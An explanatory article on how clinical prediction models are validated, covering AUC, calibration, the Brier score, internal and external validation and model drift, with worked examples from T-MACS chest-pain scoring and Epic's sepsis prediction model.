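# What validation in a distant population shows about a clinical AI prediction model's reliability in its target population

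## What does it mean to validate a prediction model, and for whom?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's risk from recorded characteristics, called predictors, such as age, blood pressure, a laboratory value or a finding on a scan. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance of a later event, such as a stroke in the next ten years. Most older models are regression equations, while newer ones often come from machine learning. A few are well known in medicine, such as the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures. Researchers publish thousands of prediction models a year, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting such work (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). Very few enter routine practice, partly because nobody has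 tested them properly in the patients they are for (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*).

T-MACS, short for Troponin-only Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes, did reach practice, and it is small enough to write out in full. Emergency doctors across Greater Manchester use it when someone arrives with chest pain that might be a heart attack. Six of its seven predictors are yes-or-no questions. The seventh is the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, give the equation:

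log-odds = 1.713 × (signs of poor blood supply on the ECG) + 0.847 × (worsening angina) + 0.607 × (pain spreading to the right arm) + 1.417 × (vomiting) + 2.058 × (visible sweating) + 1.208 × (low blood pressure) + 0.089 × (troponin, in ng/L) − 4.766

Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and a log-odds of L corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^−L). A man with a troponin of 8.2 and six noes has a log-odds of −4.04 and a risk of 1.7%. T-MACS classes patients with a risk below 2% as very low risk, so he can go home. If the same man were sweating, his risk would be 12% and he should be on a ward.

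Only the outcomes of many patients can show whether predicted risks, such as this man's 1.7%, are accurate. His outcome alone can't, because if he has a heart attack, he may be one of the 17 in every 1,000 such men who do.

### Scoring the predictions

A model's predictions can be scored in several ways, which can give conflicting results. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main ones with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer.

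Discrimination is a model's ability to tell patients with the outcome from patients without it. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve, also known as the c-statistic). If every woman who had cancer is paired with every woman who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the woman with cancer got the higher predicted risk. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so it ranked 91% of pairs correctly; random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman's predicted risk would then exceed 1%, far below the 10% at which surgeons often choose the more extensive operation.

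Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. The crudest check is the O:E ratio, which is the observed number of events divided by the expected number, the sum of the predicted risks. ADNEX had an O:E ratio of 1.23, with 434 cancers observed and about 353 expected. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a ratio below 1 means that it overestimates risk.

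A model's average predicted risk can be right even when its individual predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. The calibration slope measures this error. To calculate it, analysts fit a logistic regression to the test data with the model's predicted log-odds as the only input, and the coefficient on that input is the slope. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is close to 1.

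Neither the O:E ratio nor the calibration slope is enough on its own. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model of death after a heart attack that had a near-perfect O:E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of only 0.72, because it overestimated high risks. Their other example, a model of breast cancer recurrence, had an acceptable slope of 1.10 but underestimated risk overall, with an O:E ratio of 1.27. This is why statisticians ask for a calibration plot, a curve of observed against predicted risk over the whole range. The plot for the heart attack model showed poor calibration above a predicted risk of about 20%, but very good calibration between 5% and 10%, where Riley and colleagues think treatment decisions are more likely to be made.

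The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, but the score also depends on how common the event is. Giving every patient the average risk scores 0.25 where half of them have the event and 0.09 where a tenth do. So a better Brier score in another hospital may only mean that the event is rarer there.

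None of these measures is enough to determine whether doctors should use a model. That requires weighing missed cases against needless treatment, and the right balance depends on the clinical decision.

### Which patients?

Each of these figures comes from a particular group of patients and changes with the group. The development data are the records researchers used to build the model. The target population is the patients for whom clinicians intend to use it. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the population, such as people of a certain age or with a certain disease, from the setting where the model is used, such as a general practice, an emergency department or a specialist hospital. Both matter. People with chest pain who see their family doctor differ from those who arrive by ambulance, even in the same town.

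The easiest way to test a model is to run it on the data used to develop it, but this makes the model look better than it is. The model partly fits chance patterns in those records that will not recur in new data, a fault known as overfitting. Collins and colleagues show how misleading this test can be, using samples of different sizes to build models that predict death after injury. The AUC was 0.815 with all the data, but models built and tested on the same small sample had AUCs from 0.7 to nearly 1.

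Internal validation estimates a model's performance in the population that supplied the development data, corrected for overfitting. One good method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws a random sample of patients from the development data, with replacement and of the same size, and rebuilds the model from scratch in that sample. The rebuilt model will do better in its own sample than in the original data, and the difference measures overfitting. The analyst repeats this about 500 times and subtracts the average difference from the original model's performance in the development data. Sperrin and colleagues cite a model of muscle injury in elite footballers whose AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.59 after such a correction, losing over a third of its margin above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

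External validation tests the model on data that played no part in its development, usually from another place or time. Temporal validation, on later patients from the same place, is one form of it. The model has to stay as it was: an analyst who re-estimates the coefficients in the new data is testing a different model. (Computer scientists often use "validation data" for something else again, the data they hold back to tune a model before its final test, as Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, point out.)

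An external validation can establish different things depending on who the new patients are. If they resemble the patients in the development data, it tests reproducibility, which is whether the model's performance holds up in similar patients. If they come from a different population or setting, it tests transportability, as when researchers try a model for adults on children. Generalisability is broader and refers to whether performance holds across several populations in which people want to use the model. The developers of a UK model of deterioration in COVID-19 examined this by building the model in eight of nine regions and testing it in the ninth, repeating the process until each region had been the test region. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

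Reproducibility and transportability both concern how the test patients compare with the development data. Sperrin and colleagues instead sort external validations by how the test patients compare with the patients for whom someone intends to use the model. Researchers may test a model in one population and setting because clinicians want to use it there. They may test it in several such populations and settings and examine how much the results vary. Or they may use a dataset because it was available, whether or not anyone plans to use the model on similar patients. Sperrin and colleagues think results from such convenient data can easily mislead, and they cite a review of COVID-19 models in which 35 external validations had a high risk of bias because of their participants or data sources.

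Sperrin and colleagues recommend what they call targeted validation, which means first deciding where and on whom the model will be used, then estimating its performance in data that match. Sometimes such data don't exist. For example, hospital B may want the model but lack adequate records, so it must rely on a test in hospital C. The differences between the two hospitals are a validation gap, which Sperrin and colleagues ask researchers to describe, starting with the setting, patient mix and eligibility rules. Some gap in time is unavoidable, because doctors always use a model after researchers have tested it.

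### T-MACS in Manchester and in Brisbane

Sperrin and colleagues illustrate the idea with T-MACS. Its developers built it on patients from one Manchester hospital and tested it in other hospitals in the city. Those tests are relevant to a health service that wants to use T-MACS in Greater Manchester, but they are of limited value to a London hospital, which needs results from London. Using T-MACS across the UK would call for tests in many UK hospitals. If performance varied little among them, that would give some confidence about the untested hospitals.

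Greenslade, Nayer and colleagues (2017), in *Validating the Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes (MACS)*, applied T-MACS to 1,244 patients with chest pain in two emergency departments, one in Brisbane and one in New Zealand. The model discriminated well, with an AUC of 0.89, but it was poorly calibrated and overestimated the risk of a heart attack at every level of predicted risk. It put 246 patients (19.8%) in the very-low-risk group, compared with roughly 40% in the study that produced the model. One of the 246, a 56-year-old man with a troponin of 8.2 and a predicted risk of 1.7%, did have a heart attack.

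Greenslade and colleagues attribute the overestimation mainly to heart attacks being less common among their patients (9.2%) than in the development data (18.5%). Some of it may arise because they drew the calibration plot for heart attacks alone, although they describe T-MACS as predicting major cardiac events in general, which 13.1% of their patients had. They also had to use substitutes for two of the seven predictors.

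For a doctor in Brisbane, these results are about the target population, so they are useful as they stand and the validation gap is nearly closed. The very-low-risk group looks safe to send home as far as heart attacks go, with one missed out of 114, but the model's percentages are too high to quote to a patient until someone recalibrates it. For a doctor in Manchester, the same 1,244 patients are a distant population and the validation gap is wide. Sperrin and colleagues judge that the study offers "little evidence" for use there.

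Even in the right city, study patients can differ from the target population. Reynard and colleagues report that 6.9% of the first 1,033 patients whose doctors used T-MACS in practice had a heart attack. That study relies on diagnosis codes, so the figure may not be strictly comparable with the others. Still, it is well below the 18.5% in the development data and closer to the rate in Australia and New Zealand. The target population is everyone who later gets a prediction in the emergency department, and the patients who agree to join a study there may not be the same mix.

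A model's performance is specific to the population in which it is measured. T-MACS had an AUC of 0.89 in those 1,244 people, but the figure may be quite different elsewhere because patients, measurements and baseline risks vary from place to place. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of death in hospital from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) was 0.65, but the range expected in a new group was 0.23 to 1.89. At the low end, the model would predict more than four deaths for each one that occurred, and at the high end, about half as many as occurred.

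A reader learns very little from the word "validated" on its own. It sounds like a seal of approval, as Collins and colleagues complain, but it need only mean that someone tested the model, which may have performed badly. Sperrin and colleagues would allow only "validated for", followed by the population and setting.

When a claim of validation doesn't say for whom the model was validated, it is easy to confuse whether the model works here with whether it works elsewhere. For doctors in Manchester who want to know whether T-MACS gives their own patients the right risks, the Brisbane calibration plot is evidence from elsewhere. They would be wrong to drop the model because of that plot, or to trust it because of the AUC of 0.89, without first asking how closely their patients resemble the ones in the study.

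## What do new data from the target population itself show?

The doctors in Manchester could test T-MACS on their own patients' records to find out how it performs in those patients. The records they have determine how they should run the test and how far they could trust its result.

### Reusing the development data

If the development data came from the target population, a bootstrap can estimate how well the model will perform in more patients of the same kind. The estimate is reliable only if the analyst repeats every step that produced the model. Suppose developers start with 30 candidate predictors, fill in missing values, keep the six predictors most strongly linked to the outcome, and estimate their coefficients. Some of those six were probably selected by chance. An analyst who keeps the same six and only re-estimates their coefficients in each bootstrap sample will miss the overfitting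 caused by that selection. In each sample, the analyst has to fill in the missing values again and select six predictors from all 30, even if they differ from the original six.

Statisticians call the average drop in AUC found by bootstrapping "optimism". It was 0.05 for the model of muscle injury in footballers. The analyst then discards the rebuilt models, since their only use is to show how much the modelling process inflates the AUC with that amount of data.

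The bootstrap also gives a corrected calibration slope, which can help adjust the model. If the corrected slope is 0.9, the model's predictions will probably be too extreme in new patients. Collins and colleagues suggest multiplying the original coefficients by the slope to make the predictions less extreme.

Cross-validation is an alternative that often works about as well. The analyst divides the patients into ten groups, builds a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until every group has been the test group. The average of the ten results estimates the performance of the final model, which the analyst builds from all the patients.

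Many developers instead set aside a random 30% of their patients for a single test. Collins and colleagues advise against this. About 15% of the injured patients in their data died. At that rate, a study of 200 patients would have about nine deaths among the 60 set aside for testing. An AUC estimated from nine deaths is almost useless, and the other 140 patients are too few to build a good model. With a very large dataset the split does no harm, but there is also little overfitting to detect. Developers who dislike the result may also be tempted to reshuffle the patients and try again.

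Sperrin and colleagues argue that a model needs no external validation if its development data are large and represent the target population, and a thorough internal validation has corrected fully for optimism. Their argument is persuasive about overfitting. But resampling takes every test patient from the same set of records, so it can't detect changes that came after those records ended, or a quirk of local record-keeping that affects all of them.

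### Later patients and other hospitals

Testing a model on later patients from the same hospitals allows for change over time. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful test of this kind at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, makes the model and lets each health system train the current version on its own patients' data.

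Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 patient visits from the first five months of 2023. Between March and August 2024, the model scored every adult in the nine hospitals every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 visits and found an AUC of 0.89. The model was left unchanged during this period, and its weekly AUC did not decline.

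A developer with ten years of records could imitate a test on new patients by building a model on the first seven years and testing it on the last three. Collins and colleagues discourage that too, because the model would depend on the earliest patients. Reversing the split would only show how well the model predicts the past. They would rather build the model on all the records and wait for new patients to test it on.

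A health system may also want to use a model in hospitals that supplied no data. Leaving out one hospital or region at a time, fitting the model to the rest and testing it on the one left out gives some idea of how it will perform there. The COVID-19 model's developers did this with nine UK regions. The nine AUCs come from temporary models, since the final model used all 74,944 patients, but they were similar enough that a hospital elsewhere in the UK could reasonably have expected a similar AUC at the time. Similar AUCs don't guarantee that the predicted risks were equally accurate in every region. Checking that requires a calibration plot for each region.

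### How good do the data have to be?

Data from the target hospital can still leave out patients who matter. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its sepsis scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed that advice in four US health systems and excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia but 30.1% at the University of Michigan. Michigan's published AUC therefore leaves out nearly a third of its sepsis patients, for whom the model gave no usable warning.

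The data also need to include enough patients with the outcome. An old rule of thumb is at least 100 patients with it and 100 without, though some researchers prefer 200 of each. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, used simulated patients to estimate how precise the results would be. In one scenario with 200 of each, a typical 95% confidence interval for the AUC was about 0.69 to 0.78. Narrowing it to a width of 0.05 would take at least 700 of each. The calibration slope is harder to estimate precisely. With about 50 patients who had the outcome, its interval was more than 0.5 wide in every scenario, so an estimated slope of 1 would be compatible with true values from 0.75 to 1.25.

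Snell and colleagues propose working out the number separately for each model:

1. The researcher makes an informed guess at how widely the predicted risks will vary among the new patients.
2. A computer generates patients with those risks and decides at random, according to each patient's risk, who has the outcome.
3. The researcher measures the model's performance in 500 such datasets and notes how wide the confidence intervals are.
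4. If they are too wide, the researcher adds patients and starts again.

A proper test of one model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, required 2,430 patients, including 531 with a clot. That was nearly twice the 1,295 patients the developers had used to build the model.

Finally, somebody has to decide who had the outcome. That is easy for death and hard for sepsis, which has no single definitive test. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores in the same patients with three definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply to hospital records:

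| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The choice of definition alone changed the AUC by 0.09. The AUC was not highest for Sepsis-3, the definition Mass General Brigham had used to train the model. A hospital has to decide which patients it wants the model to find before it can interpret any of these figures.

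Wong and colleagues point out a further weakness of such definitions. Their own definition counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors missed a case and didn't treat it, the records would show no sepsis, and a correct warning would count as a false alarm. Data on more patients from the same hospital wouldn't correct this error.

### Results go out of date

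A hospital's patients and treatments keep changing after the test, so a model's predictions can become much less accurate. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died, compared with an average predicted risk of 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk was 7.6%. The O:E ratio had fallen from 0.73 to 0.37, which means the model predicted nearly three deaths for each one that occurred.

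The predictions rose because the patients were older on average and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Meanwhile, fewer patients died. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. EuroSCORE could not adjust for those improvements, so it kept adding the same risk for age and illness as before.

The model's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. This was possible because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have seen nothing wrong.

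Using machine learning does not protect a model against drift. Researchers built several models to predict kidney injury from the records of patients in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, using methods that included logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. They tested the models on patients from later years, up to 2012. The AUCs stayed at around 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Kidney injury became less common, falling from 7.7% to 6.2% of patients, even though later patients were older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

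One remedy, which Collins and colleagues call temporal recalibration, is to use all years of data to estimate the predictors' effects but only the most recent years to estimate the baseline risk. This works if the main change is in how common the outcome is, but it won't help much if a predictor's relationship to the outcome has changed. Some researchers therefore want hospitals to repeat local validation at regular intervals.

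Drift also makes it harder to collect enough patients. A small hospital might need years to see 531 cases of thrombosis, and the oldest cases may no longer resemble current patients.

### When doctors act on the predictions

Using the model causes some of the change. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk for 100 patients and a 5% risk for another 900. Without intervention, 85 would have the event, 40 in the first group and 45 in the second. Now suppose doctors see the predictions and give the first group a treatment that halves their risk. Only 65 patients have the event. The O:E ratio drops from 1 to 0.76 and the AUC from 0.70 to 0.61. The model looks worse by both measures, although using it helped doctors prevent 20 events.

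Recalibrating the model to these results could do harm. It would lower the first group's predicted risk to 20%, and if doctors treat only patients above 30%, the next such group would go without the treatment that lowered the first group's risk. The analyst needs to know what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment, which, as Van Calster and colleagues note, nobody ever observes. EuroSCORE has the same problem. Mortality figures alone can't show how much of its overestimation came from better surgery and how much, if any, from the extra care surgeons took with patients they knew to be at high risk.

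Using a model can also make it look better than it is. When a sepsis alert appears, a doctor may respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. A doubtful case can then be recorded as sepsis because of the alert and count as a success for the model. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, in which doctors were receiving the alerts. As evidence against it, they report that sepsis was no more common after the four health systems adopted the new version than before, and that all four had already been using alerts from the old one. But this suggests only that switching versions made little difference. The earlier sepsis rates may be distorted in the same way, since doctors were already responding to alerts.

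The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided the problem because clinicians never saw the scores. Such a test is much easier to run before a hospital starts to rely on a model. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Epic had developed and tested this regression model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They applied the model to about 38,500 stays in their own hospital system from December 2018 to October 2019. Of these stays, 2,552 involved sepsis.

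Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in figures from Epic and its partners, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the alert threshold Michigan had chosen, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the stays it flagged, 88% involved no sepsis.

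Epic objected that the threshold was too low for ordinary use. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold could not have caught more than the 33% of cases that the model found at the lower one. It also would not change the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

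Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged about 38 stays for each such patient. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how much work each one causes and how much an earlier warning helps.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which Singh considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. He explained in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* that billing habits also vary between hospitals and between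 departments. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's lowest figure is 0.13. Changing the definition moved the newer version's AUC by 0.09 at Mass General Brigham, so definitions could account for much of that gap, though the two versions may not be equally sensitive to them.

Timing also matters, because a warning is no use once the doctor has started treatment. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before treatment began, and the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

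The result was clear enough for Michigan to act on. The hospital wanted to know whether the model would give early warning of sepsis, as its own doctors understood the term, in the patients it admitted, and the model mostly didn't. With 2,552 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was 0.62 to 0.64, so chance does not plausibly explain the poor performance. Even if Epic's figures were right for the hospitals and definitions behind them, the alerts would have been no better in Michigan.

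Other hospitals could conclude much less from the study. It gave them a strong reason to test the model, but no reliable estimate of how well it would perform for their patients. One later evaluation that Dutta and colleagues cite used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83. Both the hospital and the definition differed from Michigan's, so it is unclear which explains the different result.

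Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) examined this variation in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that such models might be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. Michigan's main hospital is a large referral centre, so the model might score higher than 0.63 in a community hospital.

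In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of the model in two county emergency departments in Texas, where fewer than 4% of 145,885 visits involved sepsis. Within a six-hour window, the alerts had a sensitivity of 14.7%, and the median warning time was zero minutes. A later review by researchers at Northwell Health put the model's average AUC at 0.65, as TechTarget reported in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026). Michigan's result was close to that average, but nobody could have known that from the Michigan data.

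Epic brought out a second version in 2022. It uses a different method, an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in 227,091 encounters and set the alert threshold in each health system at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
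|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems, where the old one had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. It also seems to depend less on what doctors have already noticed. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUCs fell by no more than 0.03. Dutta and colleagues are similarly positive about their results, but their AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with only the scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

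Michigan can now replace its old result with a better one, but false alarms are still a problem. Of every 100 encounters that the new version flagged there, 87 involved no sepsis. The old result still matters elsewhere because, according to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second. For those still using the first version, the Michigan study tested the right model, but on another organisation's patients from several years ago.

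The results for the second version don't transfer easily either. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. All four health systems had also tuned the model to their own records, so the table describes four somewhat different models. The next hospital to tune it will have a fifth version that hasn't yet been tested on patients.

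## Why does the same model perform differently in other patients?

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same formula everywhere, but its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Some of that spread may come from how each hospital records the predictors. Even if every hospital recorded them the same way, their patients could still differ in three ways, each of which affects a model differently.

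The three are easiest to see in a regression equation such as T-MACS. The values that go into the equation depend on the case mix, which is the distribution of patient characteristics. One hospital may see more people with a high troponin than another. The constant, −4.766, sets the baseline risk. If heart attacks are rarer in another city among people with the same seven answers, the constant is too high for that city, and so is every prediction. The coefficients describe how the predictors relate to the outcome. Visible sweating adds 2.058 to the log-odds, which may be right in Manchester but too much in Brisbane in February, when the summer heat also makes people sweat.

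Only wrong coefficients mean that the relationships the model learned between its predictors and the outcome don't hold in the new patients. A wrong constant also makes the predictions wrong, but changing that one number corrects them. A different case mix can change the AUC considerably without making any prediction wrong.

### A correct model with a lower AUC

Suppose a model gives every patient in two populations the correct risk. In population A, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 50%. In population B, half have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 40%. The average risk is 30% in both, so if each population has 1,000 patients, 300 have the event and 700 don't. That makes 210,000 pairs of one patient with the event and one without. The AUC counts a tied pair as half right.

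| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the lower-risk half | 50 | 100 |
| Events in the higher-risk half | 250 | 200 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 112,500 | 80,000 |
| Tied pairs | 85,000 | 100,000 |
| Pairs ranked wrongly | 12,500 | 30,000 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both populations, but its AUC is much lower in B, at 0.62, because the patients there are more alike. Rebuilding the model in B with the same predictors would give the same predictions and the same AUC. The Brier score is also worse in B, at 0.20 compared with 0.17, even though the event is equally common in both populations.

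Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose discrimination fell from a median AUC of 0.76 in their development data to 0.64 in new patients. The new patients came from clinical trials, which often admit people who resemble one another. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, so the narrower case mix accounts for about a third of the drop. Overfitting, wrong coefficients and differences in measurement could all have contributed to the rest.

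### When the disease is rarer

A diagnostic sign with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% is present in 80% of people with the disease and absent in 80% of people without it. If 500 of 1,000 patients in a hospital clinic have the disease, the sign is present in 400 of them and in 100 of the other 500, so a patient with the sign has an 80% risk of having the disease. If only 100 of 1,000 patients in a general practice have the disease, the sign is present in 80 of them and in 180 of the other 900, so a patient with the sign has a 31% risk.

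The sign separates sick people from healthy ones equally well in both places, with an AUC of 0.80. But a model built in the clinic would give patients with the sign an 80% risk and those without it a 20% risk, so in the general practice it would predict 356 cases where there are 100 (an O:E ratio of 0.28). Its calibration slope would still be 1, because the sign raises the log-odds by the same amount in both places. Subtracting 2.2 from every predicted log-odds would correct the predictions for the general practice.

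The same kind of correction might have fixed T-MACS's overestimates in Brisbane and New Zealand, where heart attacks were half as common as in the development data. If nothing else had differed, subtracting 0.8 from the log-odds of every prediction would have been enough. It would have lowered the man's predicted risk from 1.7% to 0.8%.

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* gives a recent example with a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUC was 0.71 in the development data and 0.72 in 100 patients from a population where the complication was less common. The calibration slope was 1.13, but the predicted odds were nearly three times too high. This looks like a difference in baseline risk alone. With only 25 cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.58 to 0.83, so the study could have missed a considerable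 change in discrimination.

### When the predictors matter less

An AUC can also stay the same when the coefficients are wrong. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with a single predictor. In the development population, the predictor had a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 3, and the AUC was 0.92. They then tried the model in two other populations:

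| | Standard deviation | True coefficient | AUC observed | AUC if the model were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied patients, weaker predictor | 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Less varied patients, same predictor effect | 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Where the predictor was weaker, the greater variety of patients exactly offset this (1.5 × 2 = 1 × 3), so the AUC did not change. But the calibration slope would be about 0.67, and the model's predictions would be far too extreme. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would wrongly conclude that the model had transferred perfectly. Where the patients were more alike, the AUC fell even though the model was correct.

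A model's AUC can fall in new patients because the case mix differs or because its coefficients are wrong for them. Nieboer and colleagues found both in patients with brain injuries. Their model used age, motor response and pupil reaction to predict death within six months. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied the development data and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In two of those studies the AUC was 0.68, but for different reasons. In one, a model with correct coefficients would have had an AUC of 0.69, so the case mix explains most of the drop. In the other, such a model would have reached 0.75, which means that the coefficients were wrong for those patients.

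### Causes and effects

Calibration did not change when the patients were more alike, and the AUC did not change when the disease was rarer. Van Amsterdam (2025) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that which measure stays the same depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors.

In prognosis, the predictors often contribute to the outcome, as when age and high cholesterol lead to a heart attack years later. In diagnosis, the outcome usually causes the predictors, as when a heart attack causes chest pain and an abnormal ECG. Van Amsterdam assumes that the distribution of causes differs between places, but that causes produce their effects in the same way everywhere. He calls a change in that distribution a shift in case mix. For a diagnostic model the cause is the disease, so his "case mix" means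 how common the disease is, which most statisticians would call prevalence or baseline risk.

His two theorems use X for the predictors, Y for the outcome (1 or 0), f(X) for the predicted risk and E for the setting.

The first theorem is about prognosis. If two settings differ only in the distribution of the predictors, a model that is perfectly calibrated in one is perfectly calibrated in the other. In symbols, the assumption is

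P_E(X, Y) = P_E(X) × P(Y | X)

where P(Y | X), the risk of a patient with given predictors, has no subscript because it is the same in every setting. The calibration error for patients with predictors x is |f(x) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)|. If that is zero for every kind of patient in the development setting, its average is also zero in any other mixture of the same patients. The new setting must not contain kinds of patient that were absent from the old one, so the theorem offers no assurance about using an adult model in children. It also requires perfect calibration at the start. A model that is wrong for people over 80 will look worse wherever there are more of them.

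The second theorem is about diagnosis. If two settings differ only in how common the disease is, the model's sensitivity, specificity and AUC are the same in both. The assumption is now

P_E(X, Y) = P_E(Y) × P(X | Y)

with some patients who have the disease and some who don't in each setting. For any threshold t, sensitivity is P(f(X) > t | Y = 1) and specificity is P(f(X) ≤ t | Y = 0). Sensitivity involves only people with the disease and specificity only people without it, so changing the ratio of the two groups affects neither. The AUC depends on nothing else.

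Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yellow fingers, for example, predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If smoking is more common in one place than another, neither theorem applies, and both calibration and discrimination can change.

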